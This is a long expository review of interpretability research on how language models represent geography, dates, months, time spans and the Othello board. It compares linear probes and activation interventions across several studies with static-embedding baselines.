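A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from which words tend to occur near it. The vector doesn't change with context, so "Paris" has the same one in "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis of world places and historical figures with static embeddings instead of a language model, using the same names, type of probe and division into training and test sets. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words.

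Predicting the coordinates from three standard embeddings gave R² values from 0.50 to 0.59. Places near one another tend to occur in text with the same words. Barenholtz found, for example, that names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to the names of American universities. Closeness to individual words like these correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

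Averaging word vectors can't distinguish one Paris from another, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words. Each article's vector reflects the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. With these vectors, R² rose to 0.79. Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, reached 0.88 on the full test set. The comparison below covers only places that have an article vector, which are somewhat easier for every method. Each cell gives figures for latitude and longitude. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller and weaker language model.

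| | R² | Ordering within countries (r) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz then calculated how the invented model would score on the real world. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and always predicts the average position of that country's training places, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both scores are higher than those of any of the language models, including the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for a model ten times the size. An R² of 0.9 for places around the world is therefore possible without any information about where places are within their countries.

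The middle column of the table shows how well each method's predictions correlate with the true positions of places within a country. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the true positions perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Llama-2-7B does best, but its correlations are weak.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every method then did worse than guessing the average position of the test places. For places in the Americas, Llama-2-7B's probe missed the longitude by a median of about 150 degrees, which is most of the way to the other side of the world.

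This is a harsh test, and failing it counts against only one format, in which longitude corresponds to distance along a single straight line in the activations. A model could also encode places as points on a globe, with three coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth. Longitude is not a weighted sum of those coordinates, so a linear probe trained without places in the Americas would make large errors there even if the model's geography were perfect. The result does rule out the simplest reading of the plotted map, that the model stores latitude and longitude in a form that can be read off directly.

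### What the language model adds

Llama-2-7B does better than word statistics. Half of its predictions are within 758 km of the right place, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors, roughly London to Athens. Much of this difference doesn't show up in R², which depends heavily on the largest errors. Pythia-2.8B, for example, has about the same R² as the article vectors but half their median error.

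The weak ordering within countries also comes partly from how the probe was trained. Nearly all the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries, so a probe trained on the whole world mostly learns to tell countries apart. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama's activations everything that a place's country could predict, and trained a new probe on what was left. R² fell almost to zero, as expected, but the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. After Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the model has information about where places are inside a country, and much of it is not in the static vectors, at least not in a form that a linear method can find.

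Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world. The article vectors had some help, since someone had already matched each name to its place, and they came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the comparison, so a larger one might do better within countries or on missing continents. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model's remaining advantage comes from richer word associations or from something different in kind.

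Word statistics contain real information about location, so a system that has learned which words go with which places has learned something about where those places are. But the comparison undermines the inference that, because a probe can recover a map from a model, the model has built one.

### Dates, emotions and pain

Barenholtz found much the same for years of death. Static article vectors reached an R² of 0.80 and Llama-2-7B 0.82 on the same people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the methods could usefully rank people by year of death within a century. Barenholtz notes that a predictor given the right century would have an R² of 1.00, but this is less damaging than the result for countries, because a century is just a rounded date and a model that is typically wrong by about 95 years can't be expected to rank people well within one.

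Leaving out data also reduced the accuracy of Llama's timeline less than that of its map. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a century, the largest model's error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz left out longer periods. When the training data included nobody who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2-7B's probe dated those people with a median error of 97 years, compared with 183 for GloVe. It did much worse on the earliest and latest periods, where it had to extrapolate beyond its training dates. The model therefore seems to have some general ordering of eras, as well as associations with each one.

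The same test is useful for claims about feelings. Barenholtz applied it to two studies. In a 2026 study, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track which emotion a character in a story feels. Tagliabue and colleagues reported a "pain axis" in 25 open models. Averaged word vectors gave a sentence about pain a higher score than a matched control sentence 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models. On stories that didn't name the emotion, the word vectors identified the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. These stories came from a replication because the originals were not public. The language models were much better than the word vectors at separating pain from intense pleasure. Both studies also reported that changing the activations changed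 what the models did, a finding that the word-vector test can't explain or refute.

### Do models use the coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark began testing whether the model uses what their probes had found by looking at single neurons, the units whose outputs make up a network's internal states. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity tracked the location or date of whatever the name referred to. These "space neurons" and "time neurons" are good evidence that the probe's results weren't all produced by the probe itself, since the neurons formed during training on text, without coordinates as labels.

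They then fixed a time neuron at different values while Llama-2-7B completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and the decade the model predicted changed with the value. When they switched off a space neuron instead, the model's predictions worsened most in particular kinds of text. For one neuron, these were descriptions of tropical climates. For another, they were mostly sentences where the model had to supply the word "Europe", such as one calling a city among the oldest in Europe. The second neuron affects what the model writes, but it could do so even if it were only a label for a region.

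Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested more directly whether GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, uses coordinates. They gave it sentences ending "is located in the country of" and adjusted the activation for the city so that a probe would place the city closer to its true position. This raised the model's accuracy at naming the country by only about a fifth of a percentage point. When they adjusted the activation in the opposite direction, accuracy fell almost to zero.

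Chen and colleagues suggest that the result is lopsided because the model was already doing about as well as it could. Alternatively, 80 rounds of pushing the activation in the wrong direction may have left it in a state the later layers could not handle. Random changes did no harm in a related experiment, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

The same team also changed the activation for Tokyo until the probe decoded it as Buenos Aires. A separate program, trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan and China, but the change was too small to alter its answer.

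Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model uses an internal map doesn't follow, because an intervention along the probe's direction changes every feature the probe combines. In the example of the invented countries, a researcher would move a Cestrian town north by changing its activation along the probe's weights for latitude, which are 60, 30 and −30. This raises the number for Aldia most and lowers the one for Cestria. Any later layer that reads the country from these numbers will shift towards Aldia, even though the model has no coordinates.

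A more convincing test would be to change the coordinates and then ask the model for them. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) came close to this in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They tested six numerical properties, including latitude, longitude and year of birth. For each property, they found the directions in the activations that best predicted the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. They then moved the activations along these directions and recorded the new answers.

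The answers tended to move the right way, but unevenly. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, Llama-2-13B correctly answered 1902. Larger and larger changes along one direction gave 1929, 1932 and 1941. Changes the opposite way gave 1887, then 1619, then 1888. For the German town of Zittau, the population jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which look like the populations of China and the whole world. The model apparently uses these directions when it produces a number, but the result is often a familiar figure instead of a slightly larger one. This is good evidence that the model represents more and less in a way it can use, and weaker evidence that it has an evenly spaced scale.

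### Arrangements that the model has to work out

A model's information about Cairo's location might consist of memorized associations, but the model can't have memorized the layout of a table that someone has just described. Many of the more recent experiments use such descriptions.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found a direction in its activations for each of six spatial relations, and the directions for "above" and "below" were roughly opposite. In a simplified two-dimensional space, the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" was within about 7 degrees of the direction for "above and right". The gap was about 28 degrees in a simplified three-dimensional space and about 67 degrees in the full space, so this simple geometry is only a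 small part of what the activations contain.

Adding one of these directions to the activation changed the model's answer to match in 74 per cent of cases. It always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 times in 100 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues made the change just before the model answered, and counted a success when the answer contained the matching word. A direction that only made the word "left" more likely would also have passed this test, even if it didn't change how the model represented the object's position.

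The most detailed study found spatial information that was useful but scattered. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three kinds of puzzle, which they had to answer at once without writing out any reasoning:

- **Relations:** combine several statements such as "A is left of B" to work out where two objects are relative to each other.
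- **Orientation:** keep track of which way someone is facing after a series of turns.
- **Movement:** follow a list of instructions and give the final coordinates.

Probes could partly recover the answers to the relation and movement puzzles, with an R² of about 0.4 at best. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the end of the network, where the model selects its next word. The probes found nothing for the orientation puzzles, on which the models' accuracy was close to chance.

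An and colleagues tested whether models use the same spatial information for different kinds of puzzle. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler patterns called features. Only 12 to 18 per cent of the spatial features were shared between kinds of puzzle. A person who pictured a scene could use the same picture to say what is on the left, what someone facing the other way would see, and where a moving object ends up. The models seem to use largely different features for each of these tasks. The features also depended partly on the language of the puzzle, even when models did about equally well in two languages.

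Some of this information affects the answers. When An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activations in a movement puzzle with ones for a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position. Deleting the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5 per cent on movement puzzles and 29 per cent on orientation puzzles, though the second figure is hard to interpret because the models were barely better than guessing before the deletion. In other cases the information seems not to have been used. The Llama model answered no more than 4 per cent of the puzzles correctly, which is worse than chance, yet the probes worked about as well on it as on a model that got half of them right. Llama may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

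Work on geographic questions has found a similar gap between having information and using it. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked small models about districts of British cities. Most of the models encoded concepts such as "west of" and "far from" in a way that carried over to new places, but they often answered paired questions inconsistently. For instance, they failed to reject "A is west of B" after accepting "A is east of B". Giving them the measured distances, and even a definition of "far" in kilometres, did not help. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, replaced activations for phrases such as "two hundred miles from" with activations for "near" in a small Google model. The effect was strongest at the number and more diffuse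 at "miles from". They regard this as preliminary.

Models also struggle with changes of viewpoint. On *SpatialText* (2026), a set of text-only puzzles, they do well with fixed directions such as north and south but fail badly when they have to describe a room as someone inside it would see it.

### Links, maps and the effect of training

A model without a map could store individual relations and combine them when needed. Given that the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the spoon, it could store the two facts separately and work out where the cup is relative to the spoon only when asked. A model with a map would instead assign all three objects positions on a line as it reads. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models solving relational puzzles mostly stored the facts separately and combined them when asked. Their causal evidence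 came from changing a small set of the internal entries in which a model stores such facts. This implanted "false memories", and the model's answers changed as the researchers had predicted.

Models with more than about ten billion parameters could still infer unstated relations, even between things with made-up names. Qin and colleagues therefore compare the models' internal organization to a cognitive map, the internal layout that psychologists think animals use to find their way. This organization serves some of the purposes of a map, but the models store relations mostly as links, with no overall coordinate system.

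Other networks do develop coordinates, and whether they do seems to depend on their training. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 networks on nothing but movements around a grid. One network, trained on random walks, formed a map-like code for position. Causal interventions showed that by its middle layers it no longer needed the list of past moves to track its position. Another network, trained to produce the shortest path to a goal, kept relying on the moves themselves. Further training on random walks made the second network more accurate in new situations but did not change its method.

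*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes networks trained on seven different tasks about the same set of cities. The cities formed differently shaped patterns in the activations depending on the task, but linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from most of them. Since probes can recover the same map from networks that arrange the cities quite differently, the map is little evidence of how a network arranges them.

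An even more basic check is to probe an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan from a trained network with an R² of 0.988. When the same kind of network had random weights, the probe still reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. Random weights contain no information about Manhattan, so about half of a perfect score came from the input and the probe. The researchers found that the trained network used a separate signal they call a "goal compass", but they did not show that the network used the map.

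### What "non-imagistic" can mean here

These findings can probably be explained without supposing that language models represent space as a picture. They give much weaker support to the claim that models have no such picture.

The world map doesn't count as an imagistic representation, because the model never represented the whole layout at once. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model one name at a time, saved 39,585 separate activations, and plotted the places together themselves.

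The activations might still preserve layout loosely if nearby cities had similar activations. Chen and colleagues tested this without a probe by comparing the distances between countries' activations with the distances between the countries on the globe. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. However, the models were small, and a country's activation also reflects its language, wealth and history, which could obscure a better spatial arrangement.

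Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, rather than a picture or a pair of coordinates, and encodes each place as a mixture of the nearest points. This conjecture would explain why probes find the right direction for a missing country but the wrong position. The researchers recommend looking for the model's own coordinate system instead of reconstructing human ones.

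A better test would be to change the model's internal representation of one city's location and then ask several questions that depend on it. A researcher could shift Oslo south and check whether the model also changes its answers about Oslo's distance from Stockholm, the direction to Oslo from Bergen, and the length of Oslo's days in June. Chen and colleagues checked only the country, and Heinzerling and Inui checked only the number they had changed. If all the answers changed together, the model would probably be using one common record of Oslo's location. That still wouldn't show that the record was a picture, because changing a single entry in a table of coordinates would have the same effect.

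## Months, years and time spans inside language models

Many people picture time as having a shape, and the shapes differ. In 1880, Galton collected "number forms", in which people picture numbers at fixed places along a line that may bend, climb or double back. Some people had similar forms for the months or the days of the week. From people's own drawings and descriptions, he estimated very roughly that one man in 30 and one woman in 15 had a number form.

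Some people involuntarily experience sequences as laid out in space, which psychologists now call sequence-space synaesthesia. The months often form a ring or an oval. Behavioural evidence supports people's reports of these layouts. Smilek and colleagues (2007) showed four such people the name of a month and then a target to the left or right. The participants responded faster when the target was on the side where that month lay in their own layout, even though the month didn't predict the target's location.

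People without synaesthesia also differ in how they lay out time. Tversky, Kugelmass and Winter (1991) asked people to place stickers for breakfast, lunch and dinner. English speakers tended to place them from left to right and Arabic speakers from right to left, following the direction of their writing. In Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in Australia, Boroditsky and Gaby (2010) found that people tended to arrange pictures of events from east to west, so the order ran from left to right only when they faced south. These tasks show how people arrange time when asked to, which may not match what they picture when they think about it.

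*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) reports that activations for months and weekdays form circles, with December next to January. A researcher who sees the year as a ring might expect a model to represent it that way too, and in one sense would be right.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle without supposing that anything pictures a year. They start with static word embeddings, which depend only on which words occur near which. Each pair of words gets a score:

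score = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. The score is 0 at chance and about 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often as by chance. Training gives each word a vector, so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the results roughly gives their score.

Suppose the score for two months depends only on the gap between them, so March and May have the same score as November and January. Then in a 12-by-12 table of scores, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This kind of table is called a circulant matrix.

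The word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table, when multiplied by it, returns unchanged except for scaling by a single number, the eigenvalue. For any circulant matrix, waves are eigenvectors. To see why, take some invented scores: 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for months one apart, 0.3 for two apart, 0.1 for three apart, and 0 for anything further. Place January at 0°, February at 30°, March at 60° and so on, and give each month the cosine of its angle. Multiplying by the table replaces March's value, 0.5, with

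0.5 + 0.6 × (0.87 + 0) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.87 − 0.87) = 1.17

The brackets contain the values for February and April, January and May, and December and June. The result is 2.34 times the value March started with. January goes from 1 to 2.34, and April stays at 0. It works for every month because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, so the months on either side always add up to a multiple of the value in the middle. Sines work in the same way and have the same eigenvalue. These are the eigenvalues for all the waves that fit into twelve months:

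| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 3.00 | 2.34 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The wave with no cycles gives every month the same number, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average before plotting. Of the remaining waves, the sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year have the largest eigenvalue. After scaling, they give each month the coordinates 0.62 cos θ and 0.62 sin θ, where θ is the month's angle. January is at (0.62, 0), April at (0, 0.62), July at (−0.62, 0) and October at (0, −0.62). Every month is 0.62 from the centre, so the months lie on a circle. The next pair of waves completes two cycles a year and gives January and July the same values. In a three-dimensional plot, this pair bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

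Karkada and colleagues measured the scores in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that the scores for months do depend mostly on the gap between the months. The circle appeared both in word vectors trained on this text and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. May was out of place in the word vectors because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, it took its expected place on the circle when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

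### Why years form a curve, and how a probe can still read them

Years don't wrap round as months do, so the first and last years of a period have neighbours on only one side, and the table is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case by assuming that the scores fall off exponentially with the gap between years, which fits the Wikipedia data well. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave climbs through most of the period, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting these two against each other gives an open curve shaped like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models.

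The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles cover events in those years that the gap between two years is no longer the only thing that determines how often they appear together.

A linear probe can recover the year from this curve because a weighted sum of waves can come close to a straight line. Take the period from 1900 to 2000, let x run from −1 to 1, and suppose that a model stores only two waves, sin(90° × x) and sin(270° × x). A probe could learn the rule

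year = 1950 + 40.5 × first wave − 4.5 × second wave

| True year | First wave only | Both waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1950 | 1950 |
| 1960 | 1963 | 1959 |
| 1975 | 1979 | 1975 |
| 2000 | 1991 | 1995 |

More waves make the estimate more accurate. The probe would score well even though the model has no single number that increases each year. The high scores that Gurnee and Tegmark got for dates are therefore compatible with a straight timeline, a horseshoe, and many other arrangements.

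### Taking away the month pairs

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing those sentences, but they instead edited the table of scores, setting the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then recomputed the word vectors, without retraining a language model.

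In theory, vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words would reproduce those zeros, and the months would not form a circle. But with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Shorter vectors can't store every score, so they keep the patterns that many words share, including the time of year. Changing 144 entries in a table of 625 million barely affects such a pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

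This is good evidence that ordinary text contains several times the information needed to produce the circle. The evidence for language models is weaker, because it consists of a close match between their activations and a theory about simpler systems. The theory also does not settle whether a model uses the circle.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A model could use the circle to find the month six months after August by going halfway round. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in two open models and concluded that the models compute with them.

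Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested how far the shape depends on the task. For each candidate shape, such as a circle, a line or a set of clusters, they calculated how far apart the dates should be. They then fitted a linear projection of the activations to those distances and measured how well it reproduced them for dates left out of the fitting.

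The prompts all described three people who did something on different dates, but they ended with different questions. When the question was who came first, a circle best fitted the models' representations of the dates at the end of the prompt. When it was who was born in spring, the dates formed clusters. So a plot of how a model represents dates may only show how it represents them for one question. The method can also only compare shapes that someone has thought of, and the scores were often so close that the researchers needed repeated resampling to choose the best fit.

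They then added noise to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the date. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had found made the model's answers worse, while noise in a random set of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently depends on something in those dimensions, but the noise would do as much damage if the model only identified the month without using the circular arrangement.

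Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, designed interventions that can tell these possibilities apart. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what is six months after August?", which it answered correctly 82 per cent of the time for gaps of up to a year. They found the month circle at the word "August". The model combines the month and the gap at the end of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32, but they found no circle for the answer there, and one appeared reliably only from about layer 22.

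Layer 18 does ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. (The section on arithmetic explains how it adds.) The best evidence comes from moving the intermediate result between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues moved it from the August question into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

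This test shows whether a model adds or moves round a circle. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, so a model that moved round a circle would reach the same point for both, while a model that adds would get 3 and 15. Llama's intermediate results differed in such cases, and when inserted into an addition problem they produced different numbers. The model gave the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. On some questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

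Each of these experiments supports a different claim:

| What the researcher changes | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The word statistics, followed by retraining | Whether patterns in text produce the circle |
| Noise in the circle's dimensions | Whether the model needs information stored there |
| A month's position on the circle | Whether the model reads the month from there |
| An intermediate result, moved to another task | What kind of quantity the model calculates with |

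Engels and colleagues' conclusion may go too far for models like Llama-3.1-8B, since changing the month a model reads will change its answer whether it then adds numbers or rotates around the circle. But the circle could be more than a by-product of text. Llama may use it to look up the starting month, and perhaps to select the final one, while doing the calculation in between with ordinary numbers. Similarly, a person who sees the months in a ring could answer the question by adding six to eight and subtracting twelve. Other models may do the calculation differently.

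### A logarithmic sense of time?

Someone who can just tell a 100-gram weight from a 102-gram one needs about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200, because the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to the starting weight. The Weber–Fechner law generalizes this: sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus, so each doubling feels like an equal step. Two recent studies report the same pattern for time in language models.

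Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models sentences that differed only in when something would happen, using ten time spans from "tomorrow" through "in a decade" to "in five hundred years". They trained a probe to separate short spans from long ones, then measured each span's position along the probe's direction. The positions closely followed the logarithm of the number of days, with each model's average R² between 0.91 and 0.95.

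But the ten spans were already roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Their ranks from 1 to 10 match the logarithms of the days with an R² of 0.99, so a model that had only put the phrases in order, with equal steps between them, would look almost perfectly logarithmic. Gupta and Shenk tested this alternative and found that the logarithm fitted better in 97 per cent of layers. However, the margin on a standard score for comparing fits was between 2.6 and 4.8, below the threshold of 6 they had set for decisive evidence. By the same threshold, a line with a bend fitted decisively better than the plain logarithm in every model. They treat the bend as a refinement at spans of several centuries.

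The study also found a wide gap between how well models encode a time span and how well they use it. Gupta and Shenk ranked each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, by how well they encoded the time span and by how much they affected the output. The top ten heads in the two rankings hardly overlapped. In Pythia-12B, for example, a probe could tell short spans from long ones in the activations 99 per cent of the time, but the model was right only 63 per cent of the time when asked directly about sentences with an explicit time phrase. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

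In Li, Yang and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, the evidence comes from judgements instead. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, rated how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were. The larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present. For two years on the same side of a reference year R, the formula that fitted most models best was

distance = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

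With R set to 2025, the distance between 1525 and 1625 is log(500/400), or 0.22. The distance between 1915 and 2015 is log(110/10), or 2.40, which is about eleven times as large even though both pairs are a century apart.

Li and colleagues say the models adopted this reference point spontaneously, but the researchers fixed it at 2025 themselves because letting it vary gave results they couldn't interpret. A separate method that didn't assume a year gave dates from 2010 to 2024 for the five models with a fairly clear reference point. This supports a reference point in the recent past, but not a particular year.

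Neither study shows that models share the mechanism behind the human law. Weber and Fechner studied how strong a stimulus seems, but the phrase "in a century" is not a stronger stimulus than "tomorrow", and the models experience no delay. Li and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with formulas rather than with people's ratings of the same years.

The text that models learn from may explain much of the pattern. People write in more detail about last year than about 1525, and the units of time they name (day, week, month, year, decade and century) are spaced more like a logarithmic scale than an even one. Li and colleagues found that years in the distant past and future also bunched together in embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. They suggest that future years look alike partly because little has been written about them. Tiblias and colleagues found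 logarithmic spacing for durations too, but warn that their labels were also logarithmically spaced and might have produced it.

A model could therefore inherit a logarithmic scale from human writing without having anything like human perception. The similarity would still be real and could help predict the model's judgements. But it concerns how the representations are spaced, and a row of positions, a single number or a set of learned associations could each encode a logarithmic scale.

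### Dates in pieces

A person is unlikely to notice any difficulty in reading "October 2034". A language model, however, receives text in chunks called tokens, which may split a date in odd places. Gemma 2 2B, for example, receives years one digit at a time. Karkada and colleagues found that its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the years end in the same digits, a result that introspection gives a researcher no reason to expect.

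In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models get dates wrong because of this splitting or because they represent time badly. They translated 750 English questions about dates, time zones and the order of events into four other languages, and wrote the dates in four formats in each language, which made 15,000 questions. They scored fragmentation from 0 to 1, weighted by how serious people judged different kinds of split to be. With the Gemma 3 tokenizer, a German date in one format scored 0.50, while the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" scored 0.78 because the tokenizer broke up the month's name as well as the numbers. They measured how well models represent time by the R² of linear probes for the year, month and day.

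The better predictor of accuracy depended on the language. Accuracy on date arithmetic had a strong negative correlation with fragmentation in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but a weak one in English (−0.17). Probe scores showed roughly the opposite pattern, with a correlation with overall accuracy of 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but 0.10 in Hausa. A combined analysis of 285,000 answers also found that fragmentation was the better predictor in Arabic and Hausa, and probe scores in English, German and Chinese. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that with enough training text, models learn to put the pieces of a date back together, and their accuracy is then limited by how well they represent the date.

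This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A generally better model may have both higher probe scores and more correct answers without one causing the other. The division into high- and low-resource languages is also rough. Arabic counts as low-resource, but its 28 GB of text in the corpus they used is much closer to Chinese's 47 GB than to Hausa's 0.3 GB. GPT-4o even scored higher in Arabic (71 per cent) than in English (54 per cent).

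The two explanations overlap because the way a tokenizer splits a year affects how the model represents it, as Gemma's similar activations for 1735 and 1835 show. To test for a causal effect, researchers could give one model the same date split in different ways and check whether its answers change. If they do, researchers could replace the activations for the badly split date with those for the well-split one. If this restores the right answer, the bad split caused the error by damaging the representation.

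## The Othello board: a representation missed by using the wrong labels

A board game is easier to study than writing about cities and dates because the rules and the position of every piece are known. Nobody can list everything a language model would have to represent to write about those topics. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves in the game Othello. They found that the network represented the board, but a simple change of labels later overturned their conclusion about the format of that representation.

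In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

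The network, known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not just memorized games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

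### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error rate for a network with random weights.

They then tried nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer between the activations and the answer. The best was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 25.4 per cent for the random network.

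But a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and compute the board from them, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Li and colleagues had guarded against this with a causal intervention. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

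They concluded that the network uses a representation of the board, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's. These are the best accuracies from the two papers:

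| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number in the activation, m, is +1 when the disc on a particular square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". Another number, t, is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's.

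| Disc | Player about to move | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe for "mine" only has to read m. But the same value of m means black on one move and white on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine m with t. Multiplying them would work, but a linear probe can't multiply two parts of the activation. It can only compute a score of the form

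a × m + b × t + c.

The two black discs get scores of a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white discs get −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c. Whatever the weights, black and white discs have the same average score, so no cut-off can put both black discs on one side and both white discs on the other. A nonlinear probe can separate them, for example by taking the absolute value of m + t, which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

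In this example, the network stores who owns each disc in the simplest possible way, and the nonlinear probe has to compute the colour. The example also roughly predicts the linear probes' accuracy with the original labels. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time, close to both measured figures.

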